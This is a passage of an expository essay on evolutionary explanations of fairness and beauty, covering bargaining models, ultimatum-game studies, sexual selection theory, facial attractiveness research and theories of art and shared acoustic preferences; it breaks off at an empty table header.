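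In a large population, strategies that earn more can become more common, either because their users have more offspring or because others copy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the usual rule for this, known as the replicator dynamics:

p′ = pW/W̄

Here p is the share of the population that uses a strategy, W is the strategy's average payoff, W̄ is the average payoff across the whole population, and p′ is the strategy's share in the next generation.

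If the cake consists of ten coins and equal numbers of people demand four, five and six, those who demand four always get them. Those who demand five succeed with two-thirds of their partners and average 3.33 coins, while those who demand six succeed with one-third and average 2. The population average is 3.11, so the groups' shares of the population change from 33% each to 43%, 36% and 21%. Demanding four is the best strategy at this point. But as people who demand six become rarer, demanding five fails less often. After two generations it earns an average of 4.25 coins, compared with 4 for demanding four, and it eventually takes over the population.

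From other starting points, a population gets stuck with unequal demands. If two-thirds of people demand four coins and one-third demand six, both types average four. Someone who demanded five would average only 3.33, so a small number of fair bargainers cannot spread. Everyone would be better off if they all demanded five, but in a population of 10,000, at least 1,334 people would have to switch from six to five at about the same time before demanding five became worthwhile.

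In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) ran the replicator dynamics from 100,000 random starting populations and reported how often each outcome occurred.

| Demands in the final population | Number of starts |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4 and the rest 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3 and the rest 7 | 8,801 |
| Some demand 2 and the rest 8 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1 and the rest 9 | 38 |

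Equal division was the most common result, but more than a third of the populations ended up in a trap. Equal division became much more common when people bargained with neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 individuals on a square grid, where each played with the eight around it and then copied the most successful of them. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of trials, after about 16 generations on average. When they kept the copying rule but chose each individual's eight partners at random every generation, the figure fell to about 68%, so the higher rate depended on having fixed neighbours.

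Fair bargainers spread on the grid because they do well together. A fair bargainer surrounded by others earns 5 from each of its eight neighbours, or 40 a round. On the border of such a patch, a greedy bargainer gets nothing from the three fair ones it faces and at most 6 from each of its other five neighbours, so it earns at most 30. The fair bargainers beside it earn 35, so it copies them.

Alexander and Skyrms intend their models to describe cultural evolution, in which strategies spread by imitation. Tennant (1999) argues in *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* that the results are very different when a model includes the genes behind the strategies. For example, if people demanded half only when they inherited two different versions of a gene, a fair couple would have fair children only half the time, and fair dealing could never become universal. The game also assumes that neither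 person has a better claim to the cake, which is seldom true of food that people have worked for.

The trait that spreads in the game is also a fixed demand rather than a wish for fairness. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell lets agents choose their own demands and gives some of them a wish for fairness. These fair-minded agents value an outcome at their own share minus a fraction of the difference between the two shares. If the fraction is a quarter, getting 7.5 units when the partner gets 2.5 is worth only 7.5 − 0.25 × 5 = 6.25 to them. Selfish agents count only their own share. Each pair bargains repeatedly, and both agents learn from their partner's past demands, while selection depends only on material gains. Fair-minded agents replace selfish ones from any mixed starting population. Their advantage depends on how quickly different pairs learn to make compatible demands and on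 which demands they settle on. In earlier models without such learning, their advantage often depended on agents knowing what kind of partner they faced.

### Choosing partners

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, trace the sense of fairness to partner choice, the ability to leave one cooperator for a better one. In models of reciprocity like the one above, neither partner can switch, so they can respond to bad treatment only by no longer helping. This can prevent outright cheating, but it does not determine how the partners should divide what they produce. A partner with no alternative may accept 10% of it because that is better than nothing.

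Someone who can easily find another partner should refuse any offer worth less than they could get elsewhere. If two people have equally good alternatives, neither can make the other accept an unequal split, even if one is a tougher negotiator. Baumard and colleagues find many signs that foragers have such alternatives. Hadza who quarrel move to another camp. Among the Chenchu of India, a man could escape disputes by moving only a few times, because there were usually just two or three other groups he could join. If he was known for bad behaviour, they might all refuse to keep him for long.

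Debove, Baumard and André (2017) simulated this process in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, using partners who contribute unequally. On average, half of the 500 individuals could produce one unit of food at a time, and the rest could produce two. When two individuals met, one proposed how to divide their joint output, and the other accepted or kept looking for a partner. Individuals inherited their offers and the smallest share they would accept. At the start, everyone offered nothing and accepted anything.

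When it was easy to find new partners, offers evolved to match contributions. Low producers gave high producers 66% of the output, high producers gave low producers 33%, and equals gave each other 50%. This is because two high producers make four units together and can get two each, so a high producer who shares three units with a low producer should still insist on two. The low producer can accept this because the remaining unit is as much as it would get with another low producer. Giving more would invite exploitation. When finding a new partner took a long time, however, proposers' offers stayed very low, whatever their partners had contributed.

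In *Partner choice creates fairness in humans*, Debove, André and Baumard (2015) assumed that everyone knew what a potential partner would offer, and they left out families and camps, which limit choice in real life. Their result also requires partners to have equally good alternatives. They note that people who compete to be chosen in experiments can become too generous or too selfish, depending on who needs whom. Differences in physical strength need not prevent fair division, though. In a companion model, *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, strong individuals ended up sharing equally with weak ones. A good hunter can ask for a larger share because he adds to what a partnership produces, whereas being good at winning quarrels gives a partner no reason to accept less.

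Some of the evidence from foragers fits the theory closely. When the Efe hunt in groups, the hunter who shoots the first arrow gets 36% of the meat on average, the owner of the dog that chased the animal gets 21%, and the hunter who shoots the second arrow gets 9%. But foragers also give meat to families with many children, whatever those families contributed. Baumard and colleagues see this as mutual insurance, which anyone might need when hunting depends on luck. A theory that allows for both merit and need might fit any division, but the insurance account does predict that people should share unpredictable food more widely than food that depends on effort. Foragers do tend to share meat more equally than gathered or cultivated food.

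### The ultimatum game in small-scale societies

Experimenters often measure fairness with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A responder who wanted only money would accept any positive amount. In Henrich's (2000) summary of results from industrial societies, proposers offer 40% to 50% on average, and responders often reject offers below 20%.

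Nearly all of these players were students, so their behaviour could have reflected either human nature or local custom. For *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (2005), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues organised experiments in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. People did not behave as pure self-interest predicts in any of these societies, but their behaviour varied far more than that of students. Mean offers in the ultimatum game ranged from about 26% among the Machiguenga, who garden in the Peruvian Amazon, to about 58% in Lamalera, an Indonesian village of whale hunters.

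Rejections varied too. The Machiguenga almost never refused an offer, even a very low one. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often made offers of more than half and often rejected them, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to the giver. Across the 15 societies, offers were higher where people bought and sold more in markets and where they gained more from working with people outside the family. In Lamalera, for example, large crews have to cooperate to catch a whale and then divide it by detailed rules. Differences in age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict how individuals played.

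The range of offers rules out a fixed, inherited demand for half, but not an inherited concern for fairness whose judgements depend on local information about who is owed what. Debove and colleagues argue that the same mental process can produce different judgements if people disagree about the facts. Among Europeans, 54% believe luck determines income, compared with 30% of Americans, which may explain why Europeans favour redistribution more, even if both groups value fairness equally. This argument is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to measure people's beliefs separately and check whether they account for the differences in offers.

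A low offer may also reveal little about someone's wider sense of justice. A member of the cross-cultural project wrote in Evonomics that games played for cash with unknown partners test the norms of markets, while social life in small societies depends on kinship, reciprocity and status. Someone who keeps the money may be planning to share it with relatives.

### Unequal shares among children and monkeys

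If people inherit a concern for fair shares, it should appear in children with very different upbringings. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues offered pairs of children a division of sweets, which one child could accept or reject for both. In all seven societies, by middle childhood, children rejected divisions that gave them less than the other child. Older children also rejected divisions that gave them more, but only in Canada, the United States and Uganda.

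A child who refuses the smaller share could be acting out of envy or rivalry as easily as a sense of fairness, since refusing keeps the other child from getting ahead. Refusing the larger share is a clearer sign that a child cares about fairness itself, and it is the response that varied between cultures. Debove and colleagues add that children react to unequal treatment as early as 12 months. That is too early for much explicit teaching, but the finding does not show that infants would give up anything to correct the inequality.

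In 2003 the primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys also object to unequal treatment. The monkeys had learned to hand an experimenter a token in exchange for a piece of cucumber. When they saw another monkey trade a token for a grape, which capuchins prefer, they often refused to trade or to take the cucumber. Researchers later reported similar reactions in several other species. If the reaction was widespread, the human concern for fair shares could be much older than human cooperation.

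A monkey that rejects cucumber after seeing another monkey get a grape may, however, be expecting something better from the experimenter rather than objecting to the other monkey's getting more. The largest analysis of the evidence, Ritov and colleagues' *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (2024), combined data from 23 studies of 18 species, with more than 60,000 observations, and found no overall tendency to refuse food because a partner got more. The studies covered only decisions to accept or refuse food, so animals might show a concern for equality in some other way. For now, though, the case that people evolved a dislike of unequal shares lacks the evidence from related species that makes the case for hunger or parental care so strong.

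This also creates a difficulty for partner choice. Reef fish leave cleaner fish that bite them instead of eating their parasites, and cleaners behave better when a potential client is watching, yet nobody thinks fish have a sense of justice. Warneken (2013), in *From partner choice to equity*, accepts much of the theory but finds that it does not explain why moral thinking is special to humans. Baumard and colleagues reply that humans have abilities, such as reading intentions and gossiping, that let them choose partners by reputation as well as by experience. This addition is reasonable, but it makes partner choice only part of the explanation.

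### Punishing for the sake of strangers

A victim who hits back may deter the next attack. In experiments, many people pay to punish someone who has wronged a stranger, and it is harder to see what they gain from this. Henrich, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson explain this behavior, and much of human cooperation, by cultural group selection.

On this account, groups develop different norms, and members punish those who break them. Punishment can sustain almost any norm, even a useless one, so groups may stay different for a long time. Groups whose norms encourage cooperation win more conflicts, attract more migrants and are imitated more, so their norms spread. Selection between groups works better on norms than on genes because migrants bring their genes but often adopt local customs, so groups that intermarry can become genetically similar while remaining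 culturally distinct. Over many generations, selection on genes could then favour people who learn norms easily and feel ashamed of breaking them.

Punishers seem to be at a disadvantage within their own group, because other members enjoy the resulting order without having to punish anyone. Boyd and colleagues showed in 2003 that this disadvantage can be small when offences are rare. Suppose that contributing to the group leaves a member 1 unit worse off, and that punishing leaves each punisher 0.1 units worse off per offender. A punisher then loses an extra 1 unit if the group has ten offenders, 0.1 if it has one, and nothing if it has none. By contrast, a contributor is 1 unit worse off than an unpunished shirker, however rare shirkers are. Once punishment has made offences rare, even modest competition between groups can outweigh the punishers' remaining disadvantage. This competition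 need not involve culture. *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (2000) models people whose genes incline them to punish for the benefit of the group, to their own disadvantage, and finds that they can spread in a population that lacks them.

Baumard and colleagues doubt that people evolved an instinct to punish for the group's benefit. Foragers rarely punish offenders, and most just avoid them. Victims who retaliate do so to protect themselves, sometimes far out of proportion to the offence. Other people join in mainly when it takes little effort or risk, or when an institution such as the state pays for it. Punishing on a stranger's behalf might also earn someone a reputation for fairness, in which case it would not be a sacrifice.

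The best evidence for the view that competition between groups gave people a drive to punish comes from the Turkana, herders in Kenya with no central government. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported in 2011 that several hundred Turkana warriors at a time, many of them neither relatives nor regular companions, risk their lives in cattle raids. The community fines or beats those who desert or show cowardice. Cooperation on this scale would be hard to maintain only by choosing better partners. The example shows that shared norms and punishment can sustain large-scale cooperation, but it doesn't show that the drive to punish came from competition between groups.

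The two accounts can also predict different punishments. If people punish to deter, they should impose harsher penalties on offences that are easy to commit. If they punish to restore fairness, the penalty should depend on the harm and what the offender gained. People in both stateless and modern societies do match penalties to the harm, which favours the fairness account, but the two accounts often predict the same penalty. Baumard and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet run the large cross-cultural experiments that could distinguish between them.

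Impartial rules are the hardest of the four concerns to explain through individual advantage. Baumard and colleagues imagine a squad of soldiers crossing a minefield. The soldiers are safest walking in single file, but nobody wants to go first, so they should take equal turns in front. Each has a reason to accept this rule as long as they all need one another. A judge deciding between a friend and a stranger has less reason to be impartial, because the friend is the more valuable partner and may expect a favour. Partner choice therefore explains fairness between partners better than it explains impartiality towards outsiders. Markets and courts require people to deal reliably with strangers, so they may explain more of this impartiality. The higher offers in market societies are consistent with that.

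### Whether fairness is only a pretence

Even if fairness evolved because it earned people a good reputation, people can still care about fairness itself. Why a motive evolved (the ultimate explanation) is different from what a person wants (the proximate explanation). Parents, for example, can love a child sincerely even though such love spread by leaving more descendants. A more serious worry is that pretending to be fair would bring the same reputation with less sacrifice, so one might expect selection to have produced skilled pretenders.

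Baumard and colleagues approach the question from the perspective of someone choosing a partner. Ann is fair because she values fairness, while Bob is fair only when it benefits him. Both have behaved well so far, but Ann is the safer partner because Bob will cheat when he thinks nobody will find out. People therefore have good reason to look for signs of the difference. Bob also has to judge every opportunity correctly. If a secret theft gains him 1 and discovery would lose him future cooperation worth 20, he loses on average if the chance of discovery is above one in 20. A person who does not consider stealing avoids both that risk and the effort of calculating it. Trivers argued similarly in 1971 that people should distrust anyone who makes amends out of calculation, because that person may later calculate that cheating is better.

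People judge motives as well as actions. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, participants read about a hospital administrator who could either save a boy's life or save the hospital $1 million. They thought best of an administrator who quickly chose the boy. When the choice was between the lives of two boys, they preferred an administrator who took a long time to decide. How long a person deliberates shows which trade-offs they are willing to consider, and it is hard to fake consistently.

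This argument shows that sincerity can be an advantage, but not everyone is sincere. Some intelligent sociopaths bargain, make concessions and give gifts only for what they will get in return. Ordinary people also behave better when their reputation is at stake. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. When the money was a windfall of $10, 19% of dividers gave nothing, but when they had earned it by answering a quiz, 79% gave nothing. This may mean that their motive to be fair was weak and the quiz gave them an excuse to be selfish, but another experiment suggests that many really thought they deserved the money. In that experiment, dividers gave more when the other player had earned the money in a contest than when a coin toss had determined the amount, although keeping it would have been just as easy.

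Selection for reputation should also affect what people sincerely value. Baumard and colleagues describe someone who would sacrifice their own interests and their partners' for the good of a larger group. Few people would choose this person as a partner, though some philosophers might admire them. If partner choice produced the sense of fairness, people should care a great deal about giving others their due and much less about maximising the total good.

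## Why people find things beautiful

People also value some experiences for their own sake. They will travel for days to see a mountain, or play the same song every evening. Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Does Beauty Build Adapted Minds*, propose that people find something beautiful if it has features that made it worth prolonged attention in the ancestral environment, even without a practical reason. They concede that this definition is too general to explain much, and they expect separate theories for faces, landscapes and the arts.

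The oldest and most developed theories of beauty are about mate choice. Darwin argued that showy traits such as the peacock's tail spread through sexual selection, which is selection through competition for mates. A long tail makes a peacock easier to catch, but it can still spread if peahens prefer it. Darwin did not explain why peahens would prefer long tails.

### Fisher's runaway process

In 1915 Ronald Fisher suggested that an ornament and a preference for it can help each other spread. Suppose some peahens prefer long tails. They mate more often with long-tailed males, so their chicks tend to inherit genes for both the tail and the preference, although only sons grow the tail and only daughters choose mates. When the long-tailed sons attract more mates, they also spread the genes for the preference, even if the tail indicates nothing useful about the male.

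Biologists doubted this argument for decades, until Lande (1981), in *Models of speciation by sexual selection on polygenic traits*, and Mark Kirkpatrick a year later put it into mathematical form. Kuijper, Pen and Weissing (2012), in *A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory*, give Lande's version as two equations for the change in one generation:

Δt̄ = ½Gₜβₜ

Δp̄ = ½Gₜₚβₜ

Here t̄ is the average size of the male ornament and p̄ is the average strength of the female preference. βₜ is the overall selection on the ornament, which combines its advantage in attracting mates with its harm to survival. Gₜ is the genetic variation in the ornament, and Gₜₚ measures how strongly genes for a large ornament are associated with genes for a strong preference. Each equation includes a factor of ½ because only one sex shows each trait. If Gₜ is 0.4, Gₜₚ is 0.1 and βₜ is 0.5, the ornament grows by 0.1 units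 in a generation and the preference by 0.025. The preference grows only because of its genetic association with the ornament. The model assumes that choosing does a female no harm and that she raises the same number of young whichever male she picks.

Evolution stops when βₜ is zero, which means the ornament's advantage in mating exactly balances its harm to survival. Many combinations of ornament and preference meet this condition, and together they form a line of equilibria. In Kirkpatrick's version, a male either has the ornament or lacks it. Suppose the ornament kills one in five of the males that have it, and choosy females favour ornamented males by three to one. If 125 ornamented and 100 plain males are born, 100 of each survive. Of 90 females, 20 are choosy, and 15 of these mate with ornamented males and five with plain ones. The other 70 choose at random and split evenly. Ornamented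 males get 50 matings and plain males get 40. Both groups therefore average 0.4 matings per male born, so neither type spreads.

In that example, 22% of the females are choosy and half of the surviving males are ornamented. With the same preference and death rate, the two types of male also balance when 12.5% of females are choosy and ornaments are very rare, or when 30% are choosy and almost every male has one. These balance points form a line. Selection pushes a population back to the line, but not towards any particular point on it. Lande and Arnold (1985) note that chance can therefore move a population along the line. In simulations by Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues, this drift could quickly split one species into two whose members no longer mated with each other. Two populations in identical surroundings could end up with very different tastes.

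The process can also run away from the line. The slope of the line is the extra preference needed to support one more unit of ornament. Each unit of ornament that evolves raises the preference by Gₜₚ/Gₜ units, or 0.25 in the first example. If the line is steeper than this, the preference rises too little to support more ornament, and evolution stops. If it is shallower, each increase in the ornament raises the preference by more than the next increase needs, and both grow faster and faster.

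Day cites studies that found a positive genetic correlation between ornament and preference in many species, which is some evidence for the genetic link the model needs. The assumption that choosing doesn't lower a female's fitness is more doubtful, since a female who inspects several males spends time exposed to predators. Kuijper and colleagues report that if choosing lowers fitness even slightly, the whole line of equilibria disappears, and the ornament and preference return to whatever is best for survival. The process can continue despite a small loss of fitness if mutations usually make ornaments smaller, or if males with smaller ornaments keep arriving from elsewhere, because choosy females then still benefit from avoiding males with smaller ornaments.

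### Costly signals

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that females prefer extravagant displays because the displays are a burden. A male that survives with a huge tail is probably in good condition. In 1990 Alan Grafen showed mathematically that such signals can stay reliable if displaying harms weak males more than strong ones.

Suppose that a male who survives will father three offspring if he displays and two if he does not. Displaying cuts a healthy male's chance of survival from 90% to 80%, and a sick male's from 60% to 20%. A healthy male then averages 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 offspring by displaying and 1.8 by not displaying, while a sick male averages 0.6 by displaying and 1.2 by not displaying. Only healthy males gain by displaying, so a female can find a healthy mate by choosing a male that displays. But if displaying cut a sick male's chance of survival only to 50%, he would average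 1.5 offspring by displaying, which is more than 1.2. Every male would then display, and females could not use the display to tell which males were healthy.

A healthy mate might give a female's young better genes, or he might feed and protect them better. Kuijper and colleagues think a preference is easiest to explain by direct benefits such as food and care, because these can outweigh what a female loses by being choosy.

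An experiment with green treefrogs shows that the link between display and health can be complicated. *Oral parasites alter male advertisement signals and female mate choice* reports that females had an estimated 87% chance of choosing an uninfected male's recorded call over a heavily infected male's. Yet they chose the calls of moderately infected males nearly twice as often as those of uninfected ones. Females showed no preference when the heavily infected male was large and the uninfected one small. The calls seem to carry some information about severe infection, but a female who relied on them would often pick an infected mate.

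### Sensory bias

A preference can also exist before the ornament does. Senses and brains evolved to find food and avoid danger, and they respond more strongly to some sights and sounds than to others. If a male happens to have a trait that triggers a strong response, females may prefer him even if they gain nothing by it. Kuijper and colleagues describe simulations in which simple artificial neural networks, trained to recognise mates, often came to prefer symmetrical ones as a by-product.

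The best-known case is the túngara frog of Central America. Males can give a simple call or add one or more short "chucks". In the early 1980s the biologists Michael Ryan and Stanley Rand showed that females choose the call with chucks about 84% of the time. Ryan and Rand later tested a related species, the Colorado dwarf frog, whose males do not add chucks. Its females still preferred their own males' calls when the researchers added túngara chucks. This suggests that the preference is older than the chucks, although a common ancestor might have made chucks that the dwarf frog later lost.

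According to UT Austin's *Which Mating Call to Choose*, blood-sucking flies and frog-eating bats also prefer complex calls. This makes chucks dangerous, as Zahavi's theory predicts, even if they first spread because of a sensory bias. Both theories are also compatible with Fisher's. A sensory bias could supply the initial preference that his process needs to start. Once males compete by displaying, the display may become so demanding that only healthy males can keep it up.

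### Whether beauty has to mean anything

The ornithologist Richard Prum argues that biologists have been too quick to assume that ornaments advertise quality. In *The Evolution of Beauty* (2017), he revives Darwin's idea that animals choose mates whose appearance pleases them, and holds that Fisher's process explains much of the ornament that results. He calls this view "Beauty Happens". He also proposes using the Lande–Kirkpatrick model as a null hypothesis, so that biologists would assume an ornament indicated nothing until they had evidence that it did.

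One reply is that Fisher's model is fragile, since it fails when being choosy lowers an animal's reproductive success. Another is that weak evidence that an ornament is a signal does not show that it isn't one. To show that Fisher's process produced an ornament, researchers would have to measure how much choosiness lowers reproductive success and how strongly the ornament and the preference for it are genetically linked, which is difficult in the wild. In *A new review (and critique) of Richard Prum's book on sexual selection* (Why Evolution Is True, 2018), the biologist Jerry Coyne thought the book's problems outweighed its strengths.

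The model also fits people less well than peacocks, because it assumes that fathers contribute only genes and that only females choose mates. Human fathers usually help to raise their children, and both sexes are choosy. Prum's demand for evidence is still useful, because many researchers have assumed without evidence that an attractive human face is a sign of good health.

### What attractive faces indicate

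Research on facial attractiveness has focused on symmetry, averageness (closeness to the average face shape in a population) and sex-typical features, such as a strong jaw in men or full lips in women. Illness and poor nutrition can disturb growth, so a symmetrical or average face might indicate that the body developed well. Sex hormones influence sex-typical features and may also affect immunity and fertility.

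These features do influence attractiveness, though not equally in both sexes. In *Predictors of facial attractiveness and health in humans* (2017), more attractive men had more masculine, symmetrical and average faces. More attractive women had more feminine faces, but symmetry and averageness made no significant difference for them. In both sexes, faces that looked fatter were less attractive.

The link with health is much weaker. *Is the human face a biomarker of health* (Obrochta, Klimek and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies that compared adults' facial features with medical records or biological samples, and called the overall evidence inconclusive. The table shows some of the results.

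| Facial feature | Measure of health | People studied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculinity | Antibodies after a hepatitis B vaccine | 74 men | Correlation of 0.47 |
| Averageness | Variety in immune genes | 80 men | Correlation of 0.42 |
| Masculinity or femininity | Variety in immune genes | 1,233 men and women | No significant link |
| All three features | Immunity to bacteria | 181 men and women | Correlations of 0.15 or less, none significant |
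| Femininity and averageness | Infections and an antibody in saliva | 590 women | Correlations below 0.13, none significant after correction |
| Symmetry | Risk of death | 292 people aged about 83 | No significant link |

The large correlations come from small samples. A correlation of 0.47 would account for 22% of the variation in men's responses to the vaccine, and one of 0.12 would account for about 1.5%. Other studies of immunity also disagree. *Facial appearance reveals immunity in African men* reported that some aspects of men's appearance were linked to a stronger immune response. Averageness made faces more attractive but was not linked to immune response. A later study, *Attractive and healthy-looking male faces do not show higher immunoreactivity*, found no link between attractiveness and a stronger immune response.

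Face shape can still indicate weight. In one study that Obrochta and colleagues describe, it accounted for 32% of the differences in body mass index and 21% of those in blood pressure. People may be noticing the shape of a fatter face rather than its symmetry.

Evidence on reproduction is no stronger. A meta-analysis by Lidborg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.10 between men's facial masculinity and measures such as their number of children, about half the correlation for men's status. The 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.21, so the true figure could be zero.

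Null results from healthy students do not rule out a stronger link between facial symmetry and health in the past. Before modern medicine and reliable food, people probably differed more in how much disease had disturbed their growth. This defence of the theory is reasonable, but it needs evidence from populations with more disease. The weak results also leave open the possibility that people like symmetrical faces because brains process them easily, as the neural networks did.

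Jones, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *What Does Women's Facial Attractiveness Signal*, reach a similar conclusion about women. One early study linked attractive faces to higher levels of the hormone oestradiol, but two later ones did not. Some studies find that women's faces become more attractive at the fertile time of the menstrual cycle, but the change is extremely small. Attractive faces are more likely to signal youth, since men in many societies prefer younger adult women, who can expect to have more children. One study also found that women with attractive faces could expect a later menopause, judging by their mothers' age at menopause, but few researchers have tested the idea directly.

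People are better at noticing whether someone is ill now. Infection makes lips and skin paler, and observers find these changes unattractive. In *Discriminating between sick and healthy faces based on early sickness cues*, 683 people looked at photographs of volunteers, some of whom had inflammation induced by the researchers, and identified the sick faces more often than chance. However, *Training Improves Avoidance of Natural Sick Faces* puts people's usual accuracy below 70%. Beauty can also mislead observers. *Facial Adiposity, Attractiveness, and Health* describes a study in which people's guesses about health became more accurate once the researchers controlled for attractiveness, apparently because observers assumed that good-looking people were healthy.

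There is better evidence that people are averse to visible illness, and that men prefer youth, than that beauty reveals good genes. But neither of these preferences explains why people find one healthy young face much more beautiful than another.

### Landscapes and the savanna hypothesis

Foragers had to choose where to camp, and a poor choice could mean hunger, thirst or an encounter with a predator. In 1992 Gordon Orians and Judith Heerwagen argued that selection gave people a liking for landscapes that offered food, water and safety. The best-known version, the savanna hypothesis, predicts that people prefer open grassland with scattered trees, like the East African landscapes where some early humans lived. Such places had game, long views and trees to climb.

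In 1982, John Balling and John Falk tested whether people are born with a preference for savanna. They showed Americans of different ages photographs of savanna, desert, rainforest and two kinds of temperate forest, none of which contained water or animals. Eight-year-olds liked savanna best, although they were unlikely to have visited one. Teenagers and adults liked the temperate forests as much as savanna. Balling and Falk inferred that the preference is inborn and that people then learn to like the places they know. They later reported that people in the rainforest belt of Nigeria also preferred savanna, which familiarity would not predict.

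Other results went against the hypothesis. When Ke-Tsung Han compared six types of landscape in 2007, students in Texas preferred tundra and coniferous forest to grassland. Such comparisons depend heavily on the photographs, since a mountain or good light can matter more than the type of vegetation. American children may also like savanna because it looks like a park. Our ancestors lived in other habitats as well as savannas, so selection might have favoured an attraction to water, greenery, shelter or a wide view wherever people found them.

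That broader idea is more plausible than a fixed preference for one habitat, but harder to refute, because almost any pleasant view includes at least one of those things. On the scale used earlier to grade evidence that a drive evolved for a purpose, the evidence for the savanna hypothesis is suggestive at best. A better test would compare how children who grew up in very different places respond to photographs that vary one feature at a time.

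The theory also doesn't explain the beauty of natural things that people couldn't live in, such as stars and fire. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that people enjoy such sights and sounds because they help tune the senses. Stars, flames, running water and pure tones look or sound much the same in every generation. If the brain inherits an expectation of how these should look or sound, it could compare that expectation with the signals from the eyes and ears and correct its own processing. A person watching a fire would experience this only as a peaceful pleasure. The suggestion is ingenious, but Tooby and Cosmides offer no evidence that people who lack such experiences see or hear less well.

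### Why people make and enjoy art

People in all known cultures tell stories, and music and decoration are nearly as widespread. *The Artistic Animal*, a profile of the scholar Ellen Dissanayake, describes her argument that anything so universal must contribute something essential to human life. But art could also be universal if it were a by-product of abilities that everyone shares. Dissanayake suggested that a biologist would treat art as behaviour, such as singing or carving, and ask what it achieves.

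The psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed in *The Mating Mind* (2000) that art is a courtship display. A male bowerbird builds and decorates a structure whose only use is to attract females. Similarly, a good song or carving might show a potential partner that its maker is intelligent, skilled and healthy enough to spend time on it. Miller pointed out that men had produced most of the jazz albums, paintings and books he counted, and that their output peaked in early adulthood. That fits his theory, but men may also have produced more because women had fewer chances to publish, exhibit or record.

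Courtship does not explain why children draw, why parents sing to babies or why whole villages dance together. The philosopher Denis Dutton defends the argument from sexual selection in his book *The Art Instinct*, but Dissanayake (2014) calls it inadequate in her review, *Denis Dutton*. She also objects that Dutton writes more about the pleasure of looking at art than about making it or taking part. Miller's theory may explain why some people want to be admired for their art, but it explains less well why an audience enjoys a recording by someone long dead.

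The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that most art has no function of its own. People like cheesecake because it combines the sweetness and fat that their ancestors needed, and he argues that art similarly stimulates pleasures that evolved for other purposes. On this view, a painting appeals to a visual system that evolved to make sense of real scenes, and a novel appeals to an interest in other people's affairs. According to the National Humanities Center's *The Adaptive Function of Literature and the Other Arts* (2009), Pinker also compares art to pornography and drugs, but allows that stories may help people plan for practical problems.

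Tooby and Cosmides long taught the same view and still regard it as the default, but they came to doubt it partly because of fiction. Accurate information is useful, so we would expect people to prefer it, yet most would rather read a novel than a textbook. People do care about truth elsewhere, since nobody would read a financial newspaper they knew printed false numbers. Fiction also affects only some parts of the mind. A lion in a film can frighten people without making them run out of the cinema.

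They propose instead that many mental abilities operate in two modes. In the functional mode, a person uses an ability for its purpose, such as using language to ask for food. In the organisational mode, the ability improves through practice, such as when a baby babbles. Selection could have made the second mode enjoyable because its benefits come much later. Throwing stones at pine cones prepares a child to hunt, and following the characters in a novel may prepare a reader to understand a difficult relative. People can keep a story's general lesson and discard its details. Someone who sees *King Lear* may learn that a person can love deeply without saying so, but should not conclude that people named Cordelia are loyal.

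The simulated agents that opened empty boxes benefited from practice in a similar way. Pretend play also fits this explanation. It begins at about 18 months in children everywhere, and some children with autism do not pretend despite a normal IQ, which suggests pretending requires more than general intelligence.

The argument is stronger for play than for art. Pinker could reply that a film frightens people because their brains respond to anything that looks like a lion, and that they stay in their seats because they know it is a film. Tooby and Cosmides predict that aesthetic activities will appeal most to people who are young, safe and well fed, but people with nothing urgent to do would also be free to enjoy a useless pleasure. The theories differ more clearly on the effects of growing up with less art. If art trains the mind, children who hear fewer stories and songs should be worse at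 the abilities these exercise, even if they get just as much conversation and attention. Tooby and Cosmides report no such test, and they add that some modern entertainment may feel improving when it isn't.

### Sounds that people and animals both like

Comparisons with other species can show whether some tastes are older than human culture. In *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals*, James, Woolley and colleagues (2026) reported an online game in which 4,196 people listened to pairs of sounds and said which they liked more. The sounds came from 16 species of insects, frogs, birds and mammals. Earlier experiments had established which sound in each of the 110 pairs the animals preferred.

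People agreed with the animals 54.0% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose to 56.4% for pairs in which the animals' own preference was at least two to one, and to 59.5% when it was at least three to one. People also answered 51 milliseconds faster, on average, when they agreed. These effects are small, but people made the same choice only 63% of the time when they heard the same pair twice. If their preferences were equally weak for every pair, even a person whose taste matched the animals' perfectly would agree with them only about 75% of the time.

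Like the frogs, people preferred lower-pitched calls and calls with added trills, clicks or chucks. They also shared crickets' preference for an older type of chirp over a recently evolved purr. But they preferred the songs of male zebra finches that had grown up without a tutor, while female zebra finches prefer the songs of males that learned from one. No single acoustic feature predicted the choices of both humans and animals across all the sounds. Bird experts and trained musicians agreed with the animals no more than other people did, although people who spent more time listening to music agreed slightly more.

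Ryan, one of the researchers, thinks the agreement reflects features of hearing that many animals share. The results fit that explanation and lend some support to sensory bias, since people gain nothing by choosing the frog with the better call. They do not show whether the shared tastes come from a common ancestor or evolved separately. Not all species prefer complexity. *Courtship vocalizations of male mice do not always attract females* found that wild female mice did not prefer complex calls to simple ones.

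Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape*, tested a taste more closely related to music. People tend to like music that is neither too predictable nor too chaotic. In the experiment, 12 budgerigars chose between perches and 32 people chose between floor mats. Each perch or mat triggered a different type of sequence of ten rapid tones, except one, which was always silent. One type repeated the same pattern, another changed its pattern after every four repetitions, and the third was random.

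| Average time per visit | Unchanging | Changing | Random | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
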